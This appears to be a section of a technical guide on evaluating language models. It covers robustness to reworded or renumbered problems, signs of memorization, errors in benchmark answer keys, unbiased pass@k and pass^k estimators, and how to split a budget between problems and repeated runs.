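Scoring is harder when the answer is a program, because many different programs can be correct. In *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson address this with Turbulence, a benchmark of 60 programming templates. One template asks for a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list, with the positions left blank. The generator fills the blanks at random, and redraws if the second position doesn't come after the first or if the pair has already been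 used. For some templates, the researchers also added values by hand to cover edge cases. A model's function counts as correct only if it is valid code, passes a fixed set of tests adapted to the chosen positions, and agrees with a known correct solution on random inputs.

### Changes of wording, numbers and structure

One GSM-Symbolic question is about a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. If the caller uses a hotel phone instead of a phone booth, only the wording changes, so the solution and answer stay the same. If the call lasts 70 minutes, the same steps give a new answer, $36. If the price of the original 60-minute call drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the structure changes because the solver has to add three parts instead of two, and the answer is $24.

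Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on all three kinds of change. They also added remarks that sound relevant but aren't. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count toward the total, but several models subtracted them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
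|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models matched patterns from their training data and could not reason logically. That was a strong conclusion even in 2024, because GPT-4o's score barely fell when names and numbers changed, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did about as well with two extra clauses as without them. Only the irrelevant remarks caused large drops in both models. Some of those questions are also a little unfair. One asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful person might wonder why the question mentions the donation.

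Later models have handled changes of wording well in at least one test. Golikov and colleagues (2026) altered the text of AIME competition problems in 13 ways. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) report in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* that this test found frontier models largely resilient.

Hao and colleagues made five variants of each of 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Four of them only rename the symbols. In a problem about the volume of a buoy, for example, the letter V becomes "volume", "calendar", "surfacearea" or a string of random letters. The fifth variant changes the setting and the answer but keeps the overall plan of the proof. The buoy now consists of one cone instead of two, but the solver still has to express volume and surface area in the same variables, eliminate one and find the maximum.

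All 18 models in the main study did worse on the fifth kind of variant, which gives the problem a new setting, than on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 78.4% of the originals, between 72.8% and 75.2% of the renamed versions, and 63.5% of the versions with a new setting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, fell from 56.6% on the originals to 32.9% on the new-setting versions, across the 76 problems for which it gave usable answers to both. Hao and colleagues interpret these drops as difficulty carrying a plan over to a new setting. Problems that need an entirely new plan are even harder to design and require a different kind of test.

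Turbulence changes only the values in a template's blanks. Honarvar and colleagues collected 1.32 million responses from 22 models and found that, in many families of variants, the models solved only some of the problems. They argue that variants of one template should be about equally difficult, so a model that succeeds at most positions in a list but fails at positions 100 to 200 has not generalized. Comparing variants is a good way to find weak spots, but a single failure at those positions could be due to chance, so the evaluator has to repeat the run before treating it as a gap.

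### Recall and duller explanations

A model that has memorized a published question can answer it without solving it, and will then do worse on variants. But a lower score on variants doesn't by itself show that the model memorized the original, since the variants may be harder.

The best evidence of recall comes from Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote a new set of problems, GSM1k, to match GSM8K in features such as human success rates, number of steps and size of answers. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models more likely to generate GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops (Spearman's r² = 0.36). Harder problems could explain a drop but not this link, so the study is stronger evidence of recall than a drop alone would be. Even in 2024, many frontier models showed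 minimal signs of recall.

The results from RV-Bench are harder to interpret. Half of its templates come from MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, and half from LeetCode coding exercises that Hong and colleagues reworded as mathematics problems because models were unlikely to have seen them in that form. Between originals and variants, o3-mini fell by 4.9 points on the MATH half and 5.0 on the LeetCode half, DeepSeek-R1 by 7.5 and 7.8, and GPT-4o by 6.8 and 11.7. If recall explained most of the drop, it should have been smaller on the LeetCode half. Either the models recognized the coding exercises in their new form, or something other than recall caused much of the drop.

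Harder arithmetic is one candidate. A MATH problem in RV-Bench starts from a right triangle with shorter sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is exactly 26 and the answer is 5/13. The template replaces the two shorter sides with random whole numbers from 5 to 30. Only 24 of the 676 possible pairs give a whole number for the longest side. For sides of 16 and 10, the solver has to take the square root of 356 and round the result. Hong and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty constant and report no significant increase in calculation errors, but randomly generated numbers will usually be less convenient than the ones the original problem's writer chose.

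Mirzadeh and colleagues also checked for this problem. Their variants have somewhat more three-digit answers than the originals, but the two models they tested on plain addition were nearly perfect up to four digits. Their statistical evidence is weaker. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the average for the variants. The researchers tested these differences as if the score on the 100 originals were exact, and most were significant. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that the originals are also a sample, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under this assumption. The 21 models are also not independent evidence, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers, most models would have scored higher on them.

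In the Putnam study, the change of setting often made the problem harder. The answer to the original buoy problem is a simple ratio, while the variant's is the root of a cubic equation. Hao and colleagues used another model to compare the difficulty of each original and its rewrite, without giving it any test results. It rated 487 of the 1,051 rewrites harder, 27 easier and the rest equally hard. On the equally hard ones, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points, compared with about 10 points over the full set, so extra difficulty may account for much of the drop. The 3.4-point drop is still larger than the drop from any kind of renaming on the same problems, and 17 of the 18 models showed a decrease.

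When each problem is run only once, a model can also appear fragile by chance. A model with a 50% chance of solving each version of every problem would miss about half of the variants whose originals it had solved, even if the new names made no difference. Hao and colleagues ran each model once per problem and found that the median model missed about 40% of the renamed problems whose originals it had solved. Overall accuracy fell by only a few points, because models also solved renamed problems whose originals they had missed.

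Changing a problem's numbers sometimes exposes a mistake caused by neither recall nor bad arithmetic. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made on a problem about a school that has 67 classrooms of 66 students and needs buses with six seats each. The model correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then rounded up to 738 as if there had been a remainder. On similar problems that the researchers generated, it made this mistake 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had many divisors. The failure is systematic because it depends on a feature of the problem, which the researchers could only find by varying the numbers.

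### When the test item is wrong

A model can also fail a variant because the variant is faulty. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) asked GPT-4o to reword mathematical theorems without changing their meaning, then asked nine models whether each statement was true. One group of rewordings replaced connecting phrases such as "if and only if". The paper's audit of 15 items from this group found that seven had changed the meaning.

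One of the original theorems states that if a number divides each of two others, it also divides their sum. The new version states that a number divides the sum "exactly when" it divides each of the two. That is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1, yet models that called it false were marked wrong. Removing the seven faulty items lowered the group's failure rate from 22.2% to about 11%.

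Genuine failures remained after the audit. Of the 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in the original wording, DeepSeek V3 changed its verdict on 4.7% in response to at least one sound rewording, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 41.9%. When Thomas and Thomas asked each question eight times, nearly all of Haiku's changes recurred, so they were not random slips. But models outside the reasoning group were limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) of output, too few to work through the statement. Haiku might do much better with a higher limit.

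Thomas and Thomas found the faulty items with little effort by looking for rewordings that at least six of the nine models failed after passing the original. This check caught all seven, but it can miss faulty rewordings that models still answer as intended. For example, GPT-4 Turbo reworded a question for MathCheck, a published benchmark, and changed "four times as old as" to "four times more than", which strictly means five times as old. The check did not flag the item because the models still gave the intended answer.

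It can also flag items that may be sound. It flagged 4 of MathCheck's 129 groups of questions, and in one of them a rewording gives a daily time as 30 minutes instead of half an hour. All four models multiplied by 30. Thomas and Thomas blame the rewording for losing a unit, but a good solver should be able to convert minutes to hours. Removing the four groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The models had been only one group apart from each other, so a small change could reorder them. A person should read each flagged item before deleting it.

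Using more model judges doesn't guarantee sound items either. Hao and colleagues accepted a rewritten Putnam problem once five judges had approved it unanimously twice in a row. Assuming the judges' errors are independent, they estimate the chance of a flawed problem getting through at less than one in ten billion. But all five judges were o3, which had also written the problems, so if it misunderstands a problem once, it may well do so in all ten judgments. A manual audit of a tenth of the problems found no substantive errors, but if 1% of the problems were flawed, a random sample of 105 would still contain no flawed ones about 35% of the time.

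### Wrong answers in the key

Problems written by people have errors too. Vendrow and colleagues examined samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and read every question on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. This procedure misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key, so their counts of faulty questions are minimums.

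The researchers removed 27 of 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and corrected the answers to three more. In one question, you had 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies and 28 cookies in total, and you must find how many bags you had. The listed answer was 2, the number of cookies in each bag. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, the researchers found 26 bad questions and one wrong answer, or 9%, although their introduction gives the figure as 5%. Faulty questions or answers caused about 77% of the models' apparent errors on SVAMP and 48% of those on GSM8K. The researchers found no errors in two of the three sets of logic problems, which programs had generated. This is a practical reason to compute answers by program.

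Models still got some questions in the cleaned sets wrong. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, failed 2 of the 274 remaining GSM8K questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 3. Errors in the original benchmark had made such failures hard to see, because people assumed that a model scoring 95% had reached the limit of what the test could measure.

Suppose a later payroll model fails on 0.1% of notes, and the firm tests it on 10,000 notes with an answer key that is wrong 1% of the time. The model makes about 10 real errors. It also gives the right answer to nearly all of the 100 notes with a wrong key, and the scoring program marks those answers wrong. The firm sees about 110 failures, or 1.1%. A perfect model would appear to fail 1.0% of the time, and a model with twice as many real errors would appear to fail 1.2% of the time.

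A larger sample wouldn't help, because the number of errors in the key would grow in proportion. The firm also can't subtract 1% from the measured failure rate unless it knows the key's error rate very precisely. If that rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.1%, the model's true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.2%. For a model that fails 20% of the time, the same key would be good enough for most purposes.

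The firm can avoid the problem by rechecking all 110 apparent failures by hand, which is far less work than rechecking 10,000 notes. People can also make mistakes when rechecking. When Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their questions with an earlier expert review, they found one where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Rechecking failures won't reveal cases where the model and the key are wrong in the same way. Suppose the firm took its key from last year's payslips, and a clerk at one branch had wrongly been paying overtime by the day. A model that used the same daily rule would match the key on every one of that clerk's notes. So the firm also needs to recheck a random sample of the answers the scoring program marked correct.

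## Scoring repeated attempts and families of variants

Suppose the payroll firm runs a model ten times on the same note, and eight of the answers are correct. The firm can estimate pass@1 for this note as 8/10, or 0.8. It would, on average, overestimate pass^5, the probability that five runs on the note all succeed, if it simply raised its pass@1 estimate to the fifth power, which here gives 0.8⁵, or 0.328.

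### Counting groups of runs

A better method is to look at every possible group of five runs from the firm's ten. Of the 252 such groups, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.222.

The general formula uses the binomial coefficient C(n, k), read "n choose k", which is the number of ways to pick k things from n when the order doesn't matter. It is zero when k is larger than n. If a model succeeds in c of N runs on a problem, the estimates for that problem are

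pass^k: C(c, k) / C(N, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

The first formula is the share of groups in which every run succeeded. In the second, C(N − c, k) counts the groups in which every run failed, and the remaining groups contain at least one success. If eight of ten runs succeed, every group of five contains a success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1. The true value must be slightly lower if the model can fail. Milletarì and Kundu, who credit the pass@k formula to Chen and colleagues, similarly warn that when a problem has no successes, the estimate is zero but the true probability may not be.

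Both formulas are unbiased, meaning their estimates would average out to the true value if the firm repeated the whole test many times. To see why the shortcut is biased, suppose the model's true success probability on the note is 0.8, so pass^5 is 0.328. The firm will see eight successes in only about 30% of its tests.

| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^5 | Shortcut |
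|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 26.8% | 0.500 | 0.590 |
| 8 | 30.2% | 0.222 | 0.328 |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0.083 | 0.168 |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | at most 0.024 | at most 0.078 |
| Average over all tests | | 0.328 | 0.406 |

The shortcut is right when the firm sees eight successes, but a lucky test raises the estimate by more than an unlucky test lowers it, so it is too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu explain this bias by noting that the shortcut is equivalent to drawing five runs from the ten and putting each one back before the next draw, so it can count the same success several times as if each were new.

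For pass@k, the shortcut is biased low instead of high. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, the unbiased estimate of pass@5 is 0.917, while the shortcut, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 0.832. Both biases shrink as the number of runs grows. With 100 runs instead of ten, the shortcut for pass^5 in the table would average about 0.336.

### Two models with the same average

Two models can both have a pass@1 of 0.8 when one always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest, while the other solves every problem on 80% of attempts.

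| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 80% of problems | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Solves every problem 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.9997 | 0.328 |

Someone who can check answers easily, as with a formal proof, should prefer the second model and rerun it until an answer passes. Without such a check, the first model is easier to work with, because the firm can learn which kinds of problem it fails and give those to a clerk. But rerunning the first model won't reveal its mistakes, since it fails the same problems every time.

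The evaluator has to score each problem separately and then average the scores. For model A, the payroll model that succeeds on 99% of routine notes, 90% of unusual ones and 40% of rare ones, pass^10 is

0.90 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.09 × 0.90¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.40¹⁰ = 0.845

If the firm instead raises the overall pass@1 to the tenth power, it gets 0.976¹⁰, or 0.784, which is the probability that the model gets ten different, randomly drawn notes right. About 78.4% of employees will get the right pay ten weeks in a row if every week's note is a fresh draw from all the firm's notes. The share rises to about 84.5% if each employee's note is essentially the same every week, because the errors then fall repeatedly on the same people.

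### Requiring most runs to succeed

Pass@k requires at least one success in k runs, and pass^k requires all k to succeed. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) introduced G-Pass@k to cover the cases in between. The evaluator chooses a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and G-Pass@k is the probability that at least τ × k of the k runs succeed, with τ × k rounded up to a whole number.

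The evaluator estimates this measure by again counting groups of k runs. The number of groups with exactly j successes is C(c, j) × C(N − c, k − j). The estimate is the sum of these numbers over every j that meets the threshold, divided by C(N, k). With eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, the estimate is 1 for τ = 0.6, 0.778 for τ = 0.8, and 0.222 for τ = 1. The measure equals pass^k at τ = 1 and becomes pass@k as τ approaches zero.

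A threshold of 0.6 would suit a payroll office that reads every note five times and accepts an answer only if at least three readings agree on it. On unusual notes, this rule would raise model A's probability of getting the correct pay from 0.90 to 0.991. On rare notes, the rule would lower that probability from 0.40 to 0.317, because a model that is usually wrong on a single reading is even less likely to be right on at least three of five.

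Liu and colleagues ran models 48 times on each problem in LiveMathBench, a set of competition and examination problems in two languages, and set k to 16. DeepSeek R1 scored 83.6% when half of the 16 runs had to succeed, 79.1% when three-quarters did, and 69.5% when all of them did. OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 76.3% to 48.3% over the same range. Raising the threshold also reversed the order of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411, which scored 47.3% and 39.4% when half of the runs had to succeed but 29.0% and 32.9% when all of them did.

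These models are old now. Liu and colleagues described such declines as significant instability, but some decline is unavoidable. A model that solved every problem 98% of the time would pass all 16 runs on only 72% of problems, and many people would not call that model unstable.

Liu and colleagues recommend running each problem N times, with N at least 3k, because they found that scores fluctuated a lot with fewer runs. Their formula is unbiased even when N equals k, although they present it as an approximation that improves as N grows. Extra runs reduce the estimate's noise, which also depends on the number of problems.

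### Twenty attempts at office work

Some real models closely resemble the two imaginary ones with the same average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office tasks at five fictional companies, including a retailer, a hotel chain and an insurer. In one task, an employee of a consulting firm asks to join the remaining onboarding courses. The AI agent must check which courses the employee is already enrolled in, add the missing ones, and leave the support ticket open until the employee finishes them.

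The agent uses software tools to look up and change records, and talks to a simulated user who reveals some facts only when asked. After each run, a program compares the final database with the correct one. A run fails if any change is wrong, missing or unnecessary, even if the agent's reply sounds fine. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the reply. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task, resetting the records before each run. The table shows the results for six of the models.

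| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as reported | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% | 44 (8.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 15.5% | 70 (13.8%) |

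GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same pass@1, but Astra's results varied across attempts on only 129 tasks, while Kimi-K3's varied on 408, about 80% of the benchmark. Astra solved 231 of its remaining tasks on every attempt and 147 on none. Among the 18 models, Astra ranked fifth on pass@1, eleventh on pass@20 and second on pass^20. Kimi-K3 ranked sixth on pass@1, first on pass@20 and sixth on pass^20. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on both pass@1 and pass^20 but only ninth on pass@20.

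The pass^20 column needs a correction. When k equals N, there is only one group of runs to pick, so the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks the model solved every time. For GPT-5.2, that is 44 out of 507, or 8.7%, but Li and colleagues report 11.75%. They used the shortcut, which gives a task with 19 successes in 20 runs a score of 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, instead of zero. As a result, Grok-4.3 has a reported pass^20 of 0.72% although it didn't solve any task in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5's figure seems to come from the unbiased method, since 47.53% is exactly 241/507. The reported figures also put Kimi-K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 ahead of Kimi-K2.6, but both orders reverse if we count only tasks solved every time.

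Li and colleagues state that the shortcut is biased. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, so it can hardly distinguish models on hard tasks. This is a drawback at k = 20, but they could have avoided it by choosing a smaller k. For example, with 20 runs and k = 5, a task with 15 successes gets an unbiased score of 0.194.

Some of the variation between runs may come from the simulated user, which is itself a language model and words its replies differently each time. Li and colleagues had two other models check 19,390 of its messages. They flagged 6.3% of all the messages, and 23.9% of those in conversations with GPT-5.2, for making unsupported claims that could affect the task or for contradicting known facts. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged messages, so the true rates may well be lower. But if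 the simulated user gives an agent false information in just one of 20 runs, the agent can lose a perfect record without having made a mistake itself.

Comparing these measures can also show what training changed. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completed tasks, and raised its pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found that its pass@20 was almost the same before and after training. They think the training mainly made the model more likely to succeed on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

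### Requiring every variant to be right

Evaluators can apply the same all-or-nothing rule to variants of a problem, as *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) does with three sets of competition mathematics problems. (This Yao is not the one who introduced pass^k.) In one problem, Alicia and Beth cycle towards each other from cities 45 miles apart, at 18 and 12 miles per hour, and the solver must find where they meet. The template changes Alicia's speed and sets Beth's so that the two still add up to 30.

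VAR-MATH uses up to five variants of each problem and reports two scores. The loose score is the average accuracy over the variants. The strict score gives credit for a problem only if the model solves all its variants, with one answer counted per variant. The table compares both scores with accuracy on the original problems.

| Model | Problems | Original | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
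| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | AMC 2023 | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | AIME 2024 | 40.8% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 51.7% | 50.9% | 29.8% |
| o4-mini-high | AIME 2025 | 93.4% | 87.0% | 76.7% |

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score as the main one. They attribute the drops to test problems in the training data and to unstable reasoning, and conclude that some reinforcement learning methods "rely on superficial heuristics". But a strict score is usually lower than the original score even if the model has memorized nothing. If a model solves the original and each of five variants with probability 0.9, and its failures are independent, it solves all five variants with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Its score falls by about a third just because it has to succeed five times instead of once.

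The loose score doesn't have this problem. Light-R1-7B-DS was as accurate on the variants as on the originals, so there is no sign that it had memorized the original answers. For the six models with seven billion parameters, the strict score was on average 48% below the original score on AMC 2023, 59% below on AIME 2024 and 73% below on AIME 2025, while the loose score was only about 15%, 16% and 14% below. The large drop in Qwen2.5-MATH-7B's loose score on AMC 2023 is better evidence of memorization, though harder numbers in the variants could explain part of it.

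A fairer comparison for the strict score would be pass^5 on the original problems. Both require five successes, so any remaining difference would have to come from changing the numbers, not from repeating the attempt.

All-or-nothing scoring makes more sense when the model's answer is a program that should work for many inputs. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) tests whether language models can turn descriptions of scheduling and similar problems into programs that a solver can run. A description may come with one set of data, and the benchmark tests whether the program also works on hidden sets. The paper reports significantly lower accuracy on the strictest of these tests.

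Failures in such a test are usually not independent, because the same program runs on every data set. Suppose a model writes a payroll program that pays overtime by the day. The program will be right for every steady week and wrong for every mixed one, so it is incorrect even if it usually works. However, the test can only catch errors that its data sets expose, and just 23 of the benchmark's 164 problems have more than one data set.

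### Easy questions in families of four

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that combines repeated runs with variants. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original, called a seed, and three variants that require the same skill. Kelly (2026) announced the benchmark on 24 November in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

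The main score is family pass^4, the probability that a model succeeds in four runs on each of a family's four questions, or 16 runs in all. Kelly and colleagues estimate it from six runs per question. A question with c correct runs gets a score of C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), which is 1 for six correct, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four, and zero for three or fewer. They multiply the four question scores to get the family's score, then average over the families. A single error in a family's 24 runs therefore reduces its score from 1 to 1/3.

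The score falls quickly even for a very good model. If a model answered each question correctly 99% of the time, its family pass^4 would be 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the table shows results for six of them.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
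| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Kelly and colleagues point out that a larger difference on family pass^4 is expected, because one failure in 16 runs fails the whole family. They also report family pass@4, which requires only one success in the 16 runs. Every model scored at least 98.5% on it, so the Family Reliability Gap, their name for the difference between the two family scores, adds little information to family pass^4.

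The question-level columns help explain where a model loses points. Astra's pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal, which means it gets nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Its family score is lower mainly because it consistently fails about a dozen questions, each of which makes a family count as failed. GPT-6.2 Sol solves slightly more questions within four attempts but is less consistent. On average across the models, consistent failures and run-to-run variation each account for roughly half of the lost points.

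Kelly and colleagues found that models that failed one question in a family had only a weak tendency to fail the others. If failures came from lacking a whole skill, a model would usually fail the other questions too. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had a family pass^4 of 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions were unrelated. In most families that the leading models failed, they had trouble with only one of the four questions.

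Different models often failed the same variant in a family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed runs. Kelly and colleagues report that this family passed a manual review, so some detail that makes the variant harder for models is a more likely explanation than a faulty answer key.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects, so the overall scores are of limited use to someone who only needs a model to read text. The mathematical and algorithmic questions are more relevant to the payroll office, and Astra's family pass^4 on those was 98.3%. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased its score on these questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on visual questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

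Refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't refuse harmless, basic questions. A payroll firm that passes refused notes to a clerk might prefer to count refusals separately.

Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had already failed, so the benchmark's scores are not failure rates for ordinary easy questions. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models on a panel failed it in at least one of four runs. They kept a variant only if it caused a failure on the same panel with two newer models added. They later dropped one variant from each family, usually the easiest for the models unless a reviewer had flagged another.

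Such a filter can make a model's failure rate look much higher than it is. Suppose an evaluator writes 10,000 easy questions and keeps the 200 that at least one panel model failed. A new model that fails 3% of its runs on those 200 and never fails on the rest would score 97% on the benchmark, but its failure rate over all 10,000 questions would be 0.06%. To convert the benchmark score into a failure rate for easy questions, the evaluator needs to know how many questions the filter removed and how the new model performs on them.

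The filter also let in some questions that were barely difficult for the panel. The five models made a combined 20 attempts at each seed, so a question that each model fails only 1% of the time would still have an 18% chance of getting in. None of the 18 models in the results was on the panel, and most are newer, so such questions may be no harder for them than ordinary ones.

People don't answer all the questions correctly either. Four people attempted each seed without tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of the four solved its seed. On the remaining seeds, people were right 90.8% of the time on average, which is below the best models' pass@1 on the full benchmark. No one answered a whole family four times, so there is no human score to compare with family pass^4.

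## Choosing how many problems and runs to use

Someone who can do 2,000 runs could try 2,000 problems once each, 20 problems 100 times each, or something in between. All these plans estimate the same average success rate, but some give far more precise estimates than others.

### Where the error comes from

Suppose an evaluator draws M problems independently from the problem distribution and runs the model N times on each. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the resulting score, which is the square of its standard error, in roughly these steps:

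1. On one problem, a run succeeds with probability p. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a single run is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is 0.5, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.
2. Averaging N independent runs on the problem divides that variance by N.
3. Problems also differ in p. If τ² is the variance of p between problems, the observed success rate on a randomly drawn problem has variance τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N, where E[ ] means the average over the problem distribution.
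4. Averaging over M independent problems divides the total by M.

The result is

variance of the score = τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(MN)

More runs reduce only the second term. A hundred runs on one problem give a good estimate of its success probability but no information about the problems the evaluator didn't draw.

Suppose the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then τ² is 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6, and a budget of 2,000 runs gives these results:

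| Problems | Runs on each | First term | Second term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.00004 | 0.00008 | 0.011 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.00042 | 0.00008 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.00417 | 0.00008 | 0.065 |

The second term is the same in every row because the total number of runs is the same. Someone who only wants to know how the model does on these exact problems can ignore the first term and would get a standard error of 0.009 from any of the three plans.

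### Runs are not extra problems

A common mistake is to treat each run as a separate problem, which makes the standard error too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a test with 20 problems and 20 runs on each, drawing the success probabilities evenly from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.4825. Treating the 400 runs as 400 problems gave a standard error of 0.025, while the correct calculation gave 0.073, almost three times as large. The pooled standard error kept shrinking as they added runs, even though the test still covered only 20 problems.

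Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found a similar error with real models. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. For the median model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems alone. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

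Repeated runs could not have helped much there. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so most of the variance came from differences between problems. Zhou and colleagues estimate that unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. They used a fairly low temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word), and runs might vary more at a higher one.

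### When to repeat runs anyway

Estimating pass^k requires repeated runs, because models with the same pass@1 can differ widely in pass^k. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%. From that figure alone, its pass^5 could have been anything from 0.5%, if every task were equally hard for it, to 34.4%, if it always solved the same tasks. Estimated from the repeated runs, it was 15.5%. The unbiased estimator of pass^k needs at least k runs on each problem, and the number of problems still limits how well the estimate generalizes.

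Repeating runs can also save money if new problems are expensive. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the most precise number of runs per problem under a fixed budget:

N = √( E[p(1 − p)] / τ² × cost of a problem / cost of a run )

For payroll model A, which succeeds on 97.6% of notes, τ² is about 0.0040 and E[p(1 − p)] about 0.0194, so most of the variance comes from the runs. If the firm pays a clerk $4 to work out the correct pay for each test note, and each run costs $0.04, the formula gives 22 runs per note. For $4,040, the firm could test 1,000 notes once each, with a standard error of 0.0048, or about 828 notes 22 times each, with a standard error of 0.0024. At the same prices, the formula gives only about five runs for the programming problems, where differences between problems account for a larger share of the variance.

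The firm can estimate both quantities from a small pilot with two or three runs per note. For each note, it multiplies the observed success rate by the observed failure rate and by N/(N − 1). The average of these products estimates E[p(1 − p)]. To estimate τ², the firm takes the variance of the observed success rates and subtracts 1/N of that average, because some of the variation between notes comes from chance in the runs.

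The number of runs can vary by problem. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a method that gives more runs to problems whose results vary more. The method reduced the variance of a benchmark's average by 12.8% to 33.6%, depending on the budget, compared with giving every problem the same number of runs. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) split a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats, and obtained intervals 30.6% narrower for the median configuration on a coding benchmark.

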